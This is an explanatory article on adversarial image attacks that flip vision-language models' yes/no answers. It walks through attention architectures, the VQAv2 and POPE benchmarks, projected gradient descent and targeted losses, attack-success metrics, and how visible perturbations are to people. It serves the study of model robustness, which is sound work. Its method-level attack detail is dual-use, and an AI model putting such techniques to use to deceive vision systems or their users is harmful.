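# Adversarial attacks on cross-attention that change a vision-language model's answers to yes/no questions

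## How a vision-language model answers a yes/no question

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and produces an answer. Given a photograph of a dog and the question "Is there a dog?", it should answer "yes". An attacker can alter the photograph's pixels so slightly that a person sees the same picture, but the model answers "no" to the same question. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) call this an adversarial image attack in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*.

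To answer a yes/no question about an image, a vision-language model has to combine the words of the question with information from parts of the image. Some models do this in dedicated cross-attention layers. Others, including most recent open ones, put the image and the question in one sequence and mix them with ordinary self-attention. An attack that interferes with this step works differently in the two designs.

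### From pixels to tokens

Nearly all of these models are Transformers, networks that process a sequence of vectors called tokens. To turn the question into tokens, the model splits it into words or fragments of words and looks up a learned vector for each. For images, the usual method comes from the Vision Transformer, introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). It cuts an image of $H \times W$ pixels into square patches of $P \times P$ pixels, which gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. It flattens each patch into a list of numbers, multiplies the list by a learned matrix to get a vector of fixed length, and adds a position embedding, a learned vector that marks the patch's position in the image.

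ViLT (Kim, Son and Kim, 2021) divides an image into 32-pixel patches and turns each patch into a token, so an image of 384 by 640 pixels becomes 12 × 20 = 240 tokens. A dog that fills a quarter of the image takes up about 60 of them. At first, each token depends only on the pixels in its own patch. The encoder's self-attention layers then mix information between patches, so by the last layer a change to the grass can alter the dog's tokens.

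Some older models use detected objects instead of patches. LXMERT (Tan and Bansal, 2019) runs a separate object detector over the image and keeps 36 objects, each with the coordinates of its bounding box and 2,048 numbers describing its appearance. One token may then cover the entire dog.

### The attention formula

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave the formula that all the models below use:

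$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The model multiplies each token that receives information by a learned matrix to get a query, which is one row of the matrix $Q$. It multiplies each token that supplies information by two other learned matrices to get a key, a row of $K$, and a value, a row of $V$. Each entry of $QK^{T}$ is the dot product of one query with one key, which is large when the two vectors point the same way.

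The symbol $d$ is the number of entries in a query or key vector. If the entries of both vectors are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$, so vectors with many entries produce large scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into regions where its gradients are extremely small, so they divided the scores by $\sqrt{d}$.

The scaled scores are the attention logits. The softmax raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of these exponentials over the row. This gives the attention weights, which are positive and add up to one in each row. Multiplying the weights by $V$ gives the output, a weighted average of the values.

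Suppose the word "dog" supplies the query, and three image patches showing the dog, grass and sky have logits 2, 1 and 0. Their weights are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the dog patch's logit drops to 1, the weights become 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. The grass and sky patches gain weight even though their logits haven't changed, because the weights must add up to one. The output can also change while the weights stay the same, if the dog patch's value vector changes.

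A real layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads, each with its own learned matrices. The original Transformer had eight heads per layer, with queries of 64 entries. One question therefore produces a separate attention map for every head in every layer. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models*, average over the heads to get one map per layer. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers, so this leaves 32 maps, each spread over 576 image tokens.

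### Cross-attention and joint self-attention

Cross-attention and joint self-attention use the same formula but take their queries, keys and values from different tokens. In cross-attention, the queries come from tokens of one modality, and the keys and values come from tokens of the other. In joint self-attention, image and text tokens form a single sequence, and all three come from that sequence.

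Böhle, Royer and colleagues (2025), in *CASA*, write the two side by side. Let $x_1 \dots x_T$ be text tokens and $y_1 \dots y_N$ the tokens of an image placed after the $K$-th text token, and let $\text{MHA}(q\,|\,k)$ stand for multi-head attention with query $q$ and with $k$ as keys and values. For the latest text token $x_T$:

$$\text{cross-attention:}\quad \text{MHA}(x_T \,|\, y_1 \dots y_N)$$

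$$\text{joint self-attention:}\quad \text{MHA}(x_T \,|\, x_1 \dots x_K\; y_1 \dots y_N\; x_{K+1} \dots x_T)$$

In models with cross-attention layers, the cross-attention softmax runs over image tokens alone, so the weights that a word places on the image always add up to one. Attention can shift from the dog to the grass, but not from the image to the text. In models that process image and text tokens jointly, one softmax covers both, so weight can also shift from the image to the text. Models with cross-attention layers still apply self-attention to their text, but with a separate softmax, and they typically add the two outputs together.

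One of the other differences Böhle and colleagues list affects how a disturbance in the image spreads. Under joint self-attention, every layer changes the image tokens. In a language model with added cross-attention layers, the image tokens stay as the image encoder produced them, and each cross-attention layer applies its own key and value matrices to them.

### Five designs

| Design | Examples | Source of queries | Source of keys and values |
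|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-stream | LXMERT, VLE | Each modality in turn | The other modality |
| Single-stream | ViLT, VisualBERT | All tokens | All tokens |
| Cross-attention layers inside a language model | Flamingo, Llama 3.2 Vision | Text tokens | Image tokens |
| Query module | BLIP-2 | Learned query vectors | Image tokens |
| One sequence inside a language model | LLaVA, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL-2.5 | All tokens | The same token and all earlier ones |

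**Dual-stream models** process the image and the question separately before combining them. LXMERT has nine layers for the question alone, five for the detected objects alone, and then five that connect them. In each connecting layer, words and objects attend to each other, and then self-attention runs within each modality. VLE has a similar design with newer parts. According to *Probing the Robustness of Vision-Language Pretrained Models* (Guan, Ding and colleagues, 2024), its image encoder comes from CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions, and its text encoder comes from the language model DeBERTa-v2.

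**Single-stream models** have no such connecting layers. ViLT adds a learned vector to each token to mark it as text or image, joins all the tokens into one sequence, and runs twelve layers of self-attention over them. *VisualBERT* (2019) describes the same arrangement with detected regions in place of patches. Text and image tokens can attend to each other from the first layer on, so the token "dog" can draw on the image patches and vice versa.

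**Language models with inserted cross-attention** start from a network that already handles text. Flamingo keeps this network frozen and adds gated cross-attention layers that read from the image. *Flamingo* (2022) reports one such layer before every block of the 3-billion-parameter model, before every fourth block at 9 billion, and before every seventh at 80 billion. Fox and colleagues report that Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision has a cross-attention layer after every fourth self-attention layer. Meta also kept the language model's parameters fixed while training the new layers. Between cross-attention layers, the text tokens pass through ordinary layers where no image tokens are present.

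**BLIP-2** uses cross-attention earlier, in a small module called the Q-Former that sits between the image encoder and the language model. The queries come from a set of learned vectors, and the keys and values come from the encoder's output. This cross-attention compresses the image into a small set of tokens, which the language model receives instead of the original patches.

**LLaVA, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL-2.5** use a simpler design. An image encoder turns the picture into tokens, a connector converts them to the format of the language model's word vectors, and the language model processes them in sequence with the text. In LLaVA, the connector is a trained projection. The language model is causal, so each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If the image precedes the question, the word "dog" in the question can attend to the image tokens, but they cannot attend to it.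 ViLT's joint self-attention lets image and text tokens attend to each other regardless of order.

Wen and colleagues use "cross-modal attention" for the weights from the answer token to the image tokens in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. The term can mislead, because these weights come from joint self-attention, and neither model has a cross-attention layer between text and image.

The one-sequence design is the most common in 2026, at least among models whose architecture is public. Böhle and colleagues call it the dominant paradigm and describe cross-attention models as scarce. The three open models that Wen and colleagues chose as representative in September 2026 all join image and text in one sequence. Less is known about closed models. Fox and colleagues note that OpenAI has not disclosed the architecture of GPT-4V.

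Performance is the usual explanation for the shift from cross-attention to projection layers. Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) say in *V-SEAM* that models with a projection layer typically do better than those with cross-attention. Böhle and colleagues dispute how much of that gap comes from the design. When they trained both kinds in the same way, cross-attention trailed by only a few percent on most benchmarks. In a simulated video-captioning task, it handled 6.8 frames per second, compared with 1.2 for the projection-layer model. Cross-attention may therefore return where speed matters. Researchers also still study the older designs, as Guan and colleagues did in their 2024 experiments on LXMERT, VLE, ViLT and VisualBERT.

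### Picking an answer and writing one

These layers combine the image and the question into an internal representation called fused features. The model can turn these features into an answer in two ways.

LXMERT and ViLT choose their answers from a fixed list. Kim and colleagues describe the common practice for the VQAv2 dataset, discussed below, as classification over 3,129 answers. A small network on top of the fused features scores every answer on the list, and the model outputs the one with the highest score. The list includes "yes" and "no" but also numbers, colours and names of things, so lowering the score for "yes" may make the model answer "2" instead of "no".

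Models built on a language model write their answer. In the general form that *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) gives, the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For an answer of three tokens $a_1, a_2, a_3$ to a question $q$ about an image $I$, that is:

$$P(a_1,a_2,a_3 \mid I,q)=P(a_1\mid I,q)\;P(a_2\mid I,q,a_1)\;P(a_3\mid I,q,a_1,a_2)$$

The model generates one token at a time, each conditioned on the image and all the text so far, including the question. The first token usually gives the answer to a yes/no question, but it doesn't have to be "Yes" or "No". The model can instead begin with "There is a brown dog", and the scorer then needs a rule for interpreting the response.

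In both cases one quantity tracks how close the answer is to flipping. The answer margin is the score for "yes" minus the score for "no":

$$m = s_{\text{yes}} - s_{\text{no}} = \log\frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{no})}$$

The second equality holds because a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The model gives "yes" a higher probability than "no" when the margin $m$ is positive, and a lower one when it is negative. To flip the answer, an attacker has to change the sign of $m$. If the model generates its answer or chooses from a long list, the attacker must also keep every other option's score below that of the answer they want.

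### VQAv2

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a natural-language question about an image. Researchers created VQAv2, the most widely used VQA test, because the questions in its predecessor were too easy to answer without the image. People had written those questions while looking at the image, so they tended to ask about things that were in it. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found that answering "yes" to every question starting "Do you see a", without looking at the image, gave an accuracy of 87%.

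To correct this, they paired the images. For each question, they showed a worker 24 images similar to the original and asked for one on which the question still made sense but had a different answer. A photograph of a dog on a lawn might be paired with one of the same lawn without a dog. Ten other people then answered the question for the new image. For 22% of the questions, none of the 24 images was suitable, and for about 9%, the new majority answer matched the old one. The split between "yes" and "no" still became much more even. The VQA project's website lists 204,721 images, 1,105,904 questions and just over 11 million human answers for the finished dataset.

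A model can often guess the answer from the question's wording alone. Tan and Bansal list a model that received only the question and scored 66.8% on the yes/no part of VQAv2, compared with 88.2% for LXMERT. Some correct answers evidently depend little on the picture, so changing the picture has less effect on them.

Under the formula in *VQA* (2015), an answer that $n$ of the ten people gave scores $\min(n/3, 1)$, so if six people said "yes" and four said "no", both answers earn full marks. *Natural Language Understanding and Inference with MLLM in Visual Question Answering* (2024) points out this weakness for yes/no questions in particular. An attack can therefore flip an answer without changing VQA accuracy, so a drop in accuracy does not measure how many answers flipped.

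### POPE

The Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation (POPE) is a benchmark for measuring object hallucination, the tendency of models to report objects that are absent from the image. All its questions are yes/no questions of the form "Is there a dog in the image?", with only the object changing.

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) sets out the construction. Each image gets six questions. Three concern objects that are present, known from human annotations or from an automatic segmentation tool, and their answer is "yes". The other three concern absent objects, which POPE picks in one of three ways:

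- Random sampling draws any objects that the image does not contain.
- Popular sampling takes the objects that occur most often across the dataset and are missing here. For the dog on the lawn that might mean a chair.
- Adversarial sampling takes the missing objects that most often appear together with the ones in the picture, such as a frisbee for the dog.

"Adversarial" refers only to the choice of question here. Nobody alters the image.

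With 500 images, each sampling method yields 3,000 questions. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes the benchmark as covering three image collections, MSCOCO, A-OKVQA and GQA, for a total of 27,000 questions.

Because half the correct answers are "yes", a model that always says "yes" scores 50%. Some early models came close to doing this. In the 2023 tests, LLaVA said "yes" to more than 95% of the questions under every sampling method, and its accuracy stayed below 55%. POPE therefore reports the share of "yes" answers alongside accuracy. An attack study needs that figure too, because a model this biased toward "yes" gets most of the "no" questions wrong even without an attack.

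The POPE researchers also checked whether a "no" reflects what the model has picked up from the image by comparing the answers with captions the same models wrote. Of 1,303 objects that InstructBLIP said were absent, none appeared in its captions. Of 1,445 that MiniGPT-4 said were absent, five did. This is good evidence that yes/no answers depend on more than a habit of phrasing, though it comes from two models from 2023. The researchers concede that POPE can misread an answer that contains neither "yes" nor "no", because it searches the output for those words.

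POPE covers a narrower range than VQAv2, which also has yes/no questions about actions and properties ("Is the man standing?"). But POPE's ground truth is cleaner, because each answer depends only on whether an object, such as a dog, is in the annotations.

### White-box and black-box access

An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. With white-box access, they have its architecture, parameters and gradients. The gradients measure how a small change in each pixel would change the output. The attacker can also read every attention weight and value vector. With black-box access, they have none of this and can typically only submit an image and a question and read the reply.

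Anyone can download LLaVA or Llama 3.2 Vision and so have white-box access to them. A closed commercial service returns text but does not expose its attention weights. Partial access is also possible. LLaVA uses the image encoder from CLIP, which is public, so an attacker who knows that a product uses the same encoder has access to that part of the system, even without the language model.

Attention weights are internal to a model, so an attack that uses them needs white-box access to at least one model, though not necessarily the target. The attacker can prepare the image on an open model and submit it to a closed one. If the altered image also works on the closed model, researchers call this transfer.

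## The standard attack: following the answer's gradient back to the image

An attacker with white-box access can compute how each pixel affects the answer margin and change the pixels to push the margin past zero. According to *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026), pixel attacks on vision-language models have traditionally targeted the model's answer. The loss in these input-gradient attacks contains no attention term, so the same method applies to models with cross-attention layers and models with joint self-attention.

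### Lowering the answer margin

Suppose a model correctly answers "yes" to "Is there a dog?", so the margin $m$ is positive. Let $x$ be the image, written as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the change the attacker makes. If the change is small,

$$m(x+\delta)\approx m(x)+\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i,\qquad g=\nabla_x m(x)$$

The gradient entry $g_i$ is the rate at which the margin rises as pixel value $i$ rises. One backward pass computes all the entries. It runs from the answer scores through the layers that combine image and question, then through the image encoder to the pixels. It passes through both the value vectors and the attention weights, though the signal through the weights can be weak.

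The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ limits how far each pixel value may move. Within that limit, each term $g_i\delta_i$ is lowest when $\delta_i=-\epsilon\,\text{sign}(g_i)$, and the predicted margin then falls by $\epsilon\sum_i|g_i|$. The sum is large because an image has so many pixel values. A colour image of 336 by 336 pixels, the size LLaVA-1.5 takes, has 338,688 of them. If the average $|g_i|$ is only 0.001 and the budget is 4/255, the predicted fall is about 5.3. That would flip the answer of a model that gives "yes" 99% of the probability, because its margin is 4.6.

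The gradient gives only a linear approximation of how changing the image affects the model's answer, and the gradient itself changes as the image changes. Attackers therefore usually take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

### One iteration of projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual way to take these steps. To lower the margin, the update is

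$$x_{k+1}=\text{clip}_{[0,1]}\Big(\Pi_{x_0,\epsilon}\big(x_k-\alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x m(x_k))\big)\Big)$$

Here $x_0$ is the original image, $x_k$ is the image after $k$ steps, and $\alpha$ is the step size. If a pixel value has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, the projection $\Pi$ moves it back to the nearest value within $\epsilon$ of the original. Clipping keeps every value between 0 and 1 so the result is still an image.

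*QAVA* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) takes 20 steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255, which are typical settings. For example, a red value in the dog's ear that starts at 120 on the 0–255 scale may end anywhere from 112 to 128. The attacker runs the model, reads off the margin and computes its gradient. If the gradient at this value is positive, more red supports "yes", so the attacker subtracts 2 and gets 118. This is within the budget, so the projection leaves it unchanged. Every other pixel value moves by 2 in the same iteration, up or down according to its own gradient.

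After four steps in the same direction, the ear value is 112. A fifth step would take it to 110, but the projection puts it back at 112. The budget alone would let a darker value that starts at 3 go down to −5, but clipping stops it at 0. If the gradient later changes sign, the value moves back up.

### Why a wrong answer is the opposite answer

An untargeted attack aims for any wrong answer, and a targeted attack aims for a particular one. When "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, the two are the same attack. Their probabilities depend only on the margin:

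$$p(\text{yes})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}},\qquad p(\text{no})=\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

The untargeted attacker increases the loss on the correct answer, $-\log p(\text{yes})$. The targeted attacker reduces the loss on the desired answer, $-\log p(\text{no})$. The directions in which they move the image are

$$\text{untargeted:}\;\; -p(\text{no})\,\nabla_x m\qquad\qquad \text{targeted:}\;\; -p(\text{yes})\,\nabla_x m$$

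The targeted and untargeted gradients both point in the direction that reduces the margin fastest, and they differ only in length. PGD uses only the sign of each entry, so it takes the same step with either one. Optimisers that use the gradient's length can behave differently. When the model gives "yes" a probability of 99%, the targeted gradient is 99 times as long as the untargeted one.

With more than two possible answers, untargeted and targeted attackers have different goals. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a more general margin, the correct answer's score minus the highest score of any other answer. An untargeted attacker succeeds once this margin is negative, no matter which wrong answer scores highest, while a targeted attacker still needs "no" to score highest.

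### The loss for a written answer

A model that writes its answer may produce a whole sentence, such as "No, there is no dog in the image." The attacker chooses target tokens $\hat y_1\dots\hat y_L$ and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\delta)=-\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log p(\hat y_l\mid \hat y_1\dots\hat y_{l-1},\,q,\,x+\delta)$$

where $q$ is the question. Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, use a loss of this form. At each position the attacker supplies the preceding target tokens, whatever the model would have written there itself. This practice, called teacher forcing, lets one forward pass score the whole sentence.

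A low average loss can mislead the attacker about what the model will write. If the total loss is below $\log 2$, about 0.69, every target token has a probability above one half, and a model that always picks the most likely token will reproduce the target. Above that value, the average can be low even when the model would not pick one of the target tokens, and its answer will then differ from the target from that token on.

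Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a much larger gap in *Corrupted but Correct*. They attacked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a joint self-attention model, on 200 photographs, trying to make it write "A coconut." They report that the loss could come close to zero while the model still wrote its original description. They also found that "coconut" ranked exactly 3,488th among possible next tokens after "A" on every image, attacked or not. These two findings are inconsistent, because a token at that rank has a probability of at most 1/3,488, which alone adds more than 8 to the total loss. An identical rank for 200 different photographs also looks more like a measurement fault than a property of the model.

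Yes/no attacks can largely avoid the problem by targeting the answer's first token, since no target token comes before it. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) measures the margin at that position. The attacker still has to pick the right vocabulary entries, because the vocabulary contains several versions of each word, with and without a capital or a leading space.

In *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, Jayakumar and Thilak (2026) showed how much the choice of tokens matters by running LLaVA-1.5-7B on 9,000 POPE questions. The model always began its reply with a capitalised "Yes" or "No" token that included a leading space. A readout that compared the scores of the lower-case tokens without the space misread 924 of the 1,644 "No" answers on the adversarially sampled questions as "yes". A researcher who used this readout would see flipped answers without any attack, and an attacker could push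 the difference between the two lower-case scores below zero without changing the model's reply. Jayakumar and Thilak instead compare the highest score among four versions of "yes" with the highest among four versions of "no".

### Counting flips

Accuracy after an attack is a poor measure of how many answers flipped. A model might get 850 of 1,000 balanced yes/no questions right, with its errors split evenly between the two answers. An attack that makes it answer "no" to everything loses 425 correct "yes" answers, keeps 425 correct "no" answers and corrects 75 wrong "yes" answers, so accuracy falls to 50%. An attack that reverses every answer reduces accuracy to 15%. An attacker who knows the correct answers and pushes the model toward the wrong answer on each question could reduce it to zero.

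On a balanced set of yes/no questions, accuracy near 50% may mean only that the model has lost the information in the image and is guessing or repeating one word. Neither would bring accuracy well below 50%, so a score that low means the attack is reversing the model's answers.

The F1 score, which combines precision and recall for "yes", can help tell these cases apart. On a balanced set, a model's F1 is 66.67 if it always says "yes" and zero if it always says "no". *ORCA* (2025) reports that mPLUG-Owl, under each of two attacks, had an accuracy of 50.00% and an F1 of 66.67 on two of POPE's three question sets. Only a model that answers "yes" to every question gets both figures. These results don't show that the attacks flipped any answers, because some early models said "yes" to nearly every POPE question even without an attack.

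A fairer measure of success counts only questions that the model first answered correctly:

$$\text{attack success rate}=\frac{\text{questions right before the attack and wrong after it}}{\text{questions right before the attack}}$$

Unless an attack is tested only on questions the model answers correctly, mistakes the model would have made anyway count as successes. *VQAttack* (2024) selected 6,000 correctly answered VQAv2 questions before attacking. It accepted only the answer with the highest VQA score as correct, which also avoids questions where "yes" and "no" both earn full marks.

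Random noise alone changes some answers, so a test of a gradient attack needs it as a control. In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026), a Qwen model kept between 88% and 92% of its correct answers on three visual benchmarks, averaged over 50 random pixel perturbations.

Language bias, where the model answers from the question's wording alone, needs a separate check. *Mimic and Fool* (2019) altered a blank image so that the model gave the same answer as for a real photograph, and discarded questions that already got that answer with the unaltered blank image. A flip attack can use the same test to find questions affected by language bias.

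### Early attacks on models with attention maps

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism*, tested whether attention would protect a model. They attacked MCB and N2NMN, which predate Transformer-based designs. Both systems spread attention weights over regions of the image before answering, and N2NMN also assembles a different network for each question. The loss had one term to raise the probability of a target answer, one to lower that of the model's current prediction, and a third that penalised the pixel change only when it neared the allowed limit.

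The attack succeeded on both models in all 100 hand-picked cases with plausible wrong answers, and in 94% to 96% of cases across 6,000 question-answer pairs and five images. Xu and colleagues then tried ten question-answer pairs on 5,000 images. Nine pairs worked on every image, and the tenth never worked. For MCB, the failing pair was a question about why a girl was standing with an object in each hand, with the target "playing wii". For N2NMN, it was "Who manufactured this plane?" with the target "japan".

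Xu and colleagues attribute the failures to a language prior, a learned expectation of which answers suit which questions. When they paired questions with answers of the wrong type, the attack's success rate fell to 7.8% on MCB and 4.6% on N2NMN. In one attempt to get "partly" in reply to "What animal is next to the man?", MCB's top answer was "yes", with a probability of only 4.2%. The prior protects yes/no questions much less, because both answers always suit them.

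The attack also changed the attention maps, although the loss had no term for them. In one example, both models attended to a stop sign in the original image and to a street sign in the altered one. In another, their attention shifted from the rail tracks to windows that resembled those of a bus. These few selected images don't establish that the shift in attention caused the wrong answers. In the same paper's attack on an image-captioning model, the model still located the plates in a picture but captioned them all as windows on a building. The output can evidently change while the model still locates objects correctly.

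### OpenFlamingo, a cross-attention model

Schlarmann and Hein attacked OpenFlamingo, an open version of Flamingo with 9 billion parameters. They ran 500 iterations of APGD, a variant of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

With no example images in the prompt, an attack budget of 1/255 cut accuracy from 34.72% to 1.92% on OK-VQA and from 17.94% to 3.05% on VizWiz. A budget of 4/255 cut it to 1.14% and 2.06%, respectively. These datasets mostly call for open answers, where a wrong answer can be almost anything, so these figures do not measure how often the attack flips a yes/no answer.

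Their captioning tests show that forcing a chosen output can be much harder than causing a wrong one. On 100 images at 1/255, the score for overlap with human captions was roughly half as high after ten iterations as after one, but no image produced the target caption. Targeted success rose to 12% after 100 iterations, 56% after 500 and 83% after 5,000. Shorter targets were also easier, which makes a one-token "no" about the easiest target possible. At 4/255 and 500 iterations, "Please reset your password" succeeded every time, while an eight-word sentence about vaccination succeeded 83.8% of the time.

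### Attacking the image encoder alone

In *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks*, Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues (2023) attacked the image encoder without using the language model. For POPE, they used PGD to push the encoder's output away from a caption of the picture, then asked the full model the usual yes/no questions. This takes less compute because the backward pass covers only the encoder, but the gradient doesn't depend on the question.

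| Model | POPE accuracy before attack | Budget 8/255 | Budget 51/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 85.55% | 73.13% | 58.97% |
| BLIP-2 | 77.10% | 62.67% | 55.50% |
| InstructBLIP | 82.83% | 64.57% | 52.20% |

Accuracy approaches 50% but stays above it, even at the larger budget, where the noise is clearly visible. This fits a loss of image information much better than a reversal of the model's answers. At 8/255, LLaVA's encoder matched only 7.2% of images to the right caption, yet LLaVA still answered almost three quarters of the questions correctly.

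On VQAv2, LLaVA lost the most accuracy on questions beginning with "What" and much less on those beginning with words such as "Is", "Has" or "Can". Cui and colleagues attribute this to the content of the questions, which they say often concern something other than the attacked object. Chance also explains part of the difference, since a model that can no longer use the image can still get half the yes/no answers right by guessing.

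They also tested whether extra text could make up for a damaged image. When they added a one-sentence description of the correct object to an image-classification prompt, LLaVA's accuracy under the 8/255 attack rose from 48.25% to 73.62%, and BLIP-2's from 28.64% to 87.54%. But the description points to the answer, and BLIP-2 was almost certainly reading the answer from the text. Under a stronger attack that brought its encoder's accuracy to 0.01%, it scored 98.43%, slightly more than on clean images.

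To avoid having to know the right object in advance, Cui and colleagues asked LLaVA a separate existence question for each of 20 candidate objects, each with its own description, and took the most confident "yes". Accuracy under the 8/255 attack was then 65.30%, so the benefit was smaller.

### Results for yes/no questions

Zhang and colleagues attacked InstructBLIP, which has cross-attention in its query module, using the ordinary answer loss on 32 VQAv2 images. Each altered image had to work against 50 known questions at once. The yes/no score fell 23 points, from 94.29 to 71.13, while the score for questions with neither yes/no nor numerical answers fell 49 points, from 66.98 to 17.56. These figures understate what an attacker can do to one question, because each image is a compromise between the gradients of 50 questions.

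Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, attacked one question at a time. Their Vision-language model Manipulation Attack maximises only the probability of the target tokens. It has no attention loss, and the "Attention!" in the title is the first word of a sentence they made the models write. They discuss the attention formula only to argue that small image changes affect the output more than replacing words in the question with synonyms does.

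What they changed was the optimiser. Plain PGD failed to make LLaVA write exact target sentences, which they blame partly on the abrupt corrections that projection makes. They replaced each pixel value with

$$x=\underline{x}+\sigma(z)\,(\overline{x}-\underline{x})$$

where $\underline{x}$ and $\overline{x}$ are the lowest and highest allowed values and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which always lies between 0 and 1. The attacker can then change $z$ freely, and the pixel never leaves its budget. Adam, an optimiser that keeps running averages of the gradient and its square, chooses the steps.

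The yes/no test used images from POPE and asked about an object that was present. At 4/255, the attack changed the answer to a false "no" in 100% of cases on LLaVA and Qwen2-VL, 99.83% on Phi3 and 98.97% on DeepSeek-VL. Without an attack, the rate of false "no" answers was below 1% on every model except Phi3, where it was 6.69%. All four models process image and text tokens in one sequence, so these results concern joint self-attention.

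Every correct answer in this test was "yes". A model that said "no" to everything would also have produced a 100% attack success rate, so the test cannot show that the attack can also turn "no" into "yes". The longer replies suggest that the attack changed more than the yes/no answer. When asked about an aeroplane, Phi3 said there wasn't one and described a drone, while DeepSeek-VL described a distorted, pixelated pattern. LLaVA described a train as a truck on a dirt road.

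Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the attack transfers poorly between model architectures. Near-certain success on one question therefore requires access to the gradients of the target model or a very similar one.

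## What keeps the change unnoticed

An attacker who submits a photograph to a vision-language model controls the photograph's pixels and sometimes the wording of the question. They can't edit the attention weights, value vectors or fused features of a model that runs on another company's servers. With white-box access to a copy, they can work out which features would change "yes" to "no", but those features still have to come from a submitted image or question.

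Suppose the model computes features $f(x)$ from the image $x$, and the attacker has found a change $\Delta h$ in those features that would flip the answer. They then need a pixel change $\delta$, within the perturbation budget, for which

$$f(x+\delta)\approx f(x)+\Delta h$$

There may be no permitted pixel change $\delta$ that produces a given feature change $\Delta h$. For a small $\delta$, the features move by about $J\delta$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of each feature with respect to each pixel value, so altering the image can produce only some feature changes. An experiment that adds $\Delta h$ directly to the features avoids this restriction. It can show how the later layers respond to faulty features, but its success rate is weak evidence of what an altered photograph could do.

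Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, changed the image features of Qwen3-VL, a joint self-attention model, by altering pixels. They adjusted one photograph until each of its image tokens resembled the token at the same position in a second photograph, then asked the model whether the second photograph's main object was present. The model answered "yes" for 35.0% of 469 image pairs at a budget of 2/255 and for 80.6% at 4/255. It much less often also named the new object and denied the original one, doing so for 8.7% of pairs at 2/255 and 38.2% at 4/255. On LLaVA-1.5, the method did not converge within the 500 steps they allowed.

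### Limits on the change to an image

Attackers limit a perturbation $\delta$ in three common ways:

- The L-infinity limit caps the largest change to any pixel value, $\max_i|\delta_i|$. This is the budget $\epsilon$ that the projection in PGD enforces.
- The L2 limit caps the overall size of the change, $\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}$.
- A sparse limit caps the number of pixels that change at all.

Image files usually store colour values as whole numbers, so a budget of 1/255 lets each value change by at most one step in either direction. A budget of 16/255 allows up to 16 steps, about 6% of the full range.

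An L2 distance is harder to picture because very different changes can have the same distance. *VEAttack* (2025), which attacks only the image encoder, reports an average of 4.39 over 500 altered images. In an image of 336 by 336 pixels, moving every value by 2 steps gives a distance of about 4.6. So does turning seven black pixels white, which would show up as specks on a dark background.

None of these limits depends on what is in the picture. Noise of 8 steps can be invisible in grass but visible in a clear sky. Noise with a recognisable shape is also easier to spot. In the examples that *VEAttack* compares, two other attacks, AnyAttack and FOA-Attack, left the outlines of fruit on a green leaf.

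### What viewers notice

In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) asked 330 people whether photographs of birds had been tampered with. Each person judged 50 images, with ten photographs each shown in their original form and at four attack budgets. Viewers spotted the tampering more than 80% of the time at 8/255 and more than half the time at 4/255, but almost always missed the smallest changes. Redgrave and Czajka suggest that changes of 8/255 may be too noticeable for the attack to count as a real success.

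These viewers had seen examples of altered images, knew what to look for, and saw the same bird several times, so someone glancing at a single photograph would probably miss more. The attacks targeted image classifiers, so noise made for a vision-language model could be more or less visible.

For *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people compared original and altered images side by side. They gave a score of 1 for no visible difference, 2 for a difference that wasn't annoying and 3 for an annoying one.

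| Budget | Largest change in steps | Share of the range | Bird photographs | Mean rating side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 1 | 0.4% | Almost always missed | Below 2 |
| 4/255 | 4 | 1.6% | Noticed more than half the time | Below 2 |
| 8/255 | 8 | 3.1% | Noticed over 80% of the time | Below 2 |
| 16/255 | 16 | 6.3% | Not tested | Above 2.5 |

A change can have a mean rating below 2 even if most viewers notice it. If nine viewers in ten noticed it and gave a 2, and the tenth gave a 1, the mean would be 1.9. The two studies are therefore compatible, and both cast doubt on calling 8/255 imperceptible. An alert viewer may notice even a change of 4/255, the budget at which Wang and colleagues produced false "no" answers almost every time. Visible artefacts also appear when an attack has to work reliably against a robust network, according to *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*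 (2019).

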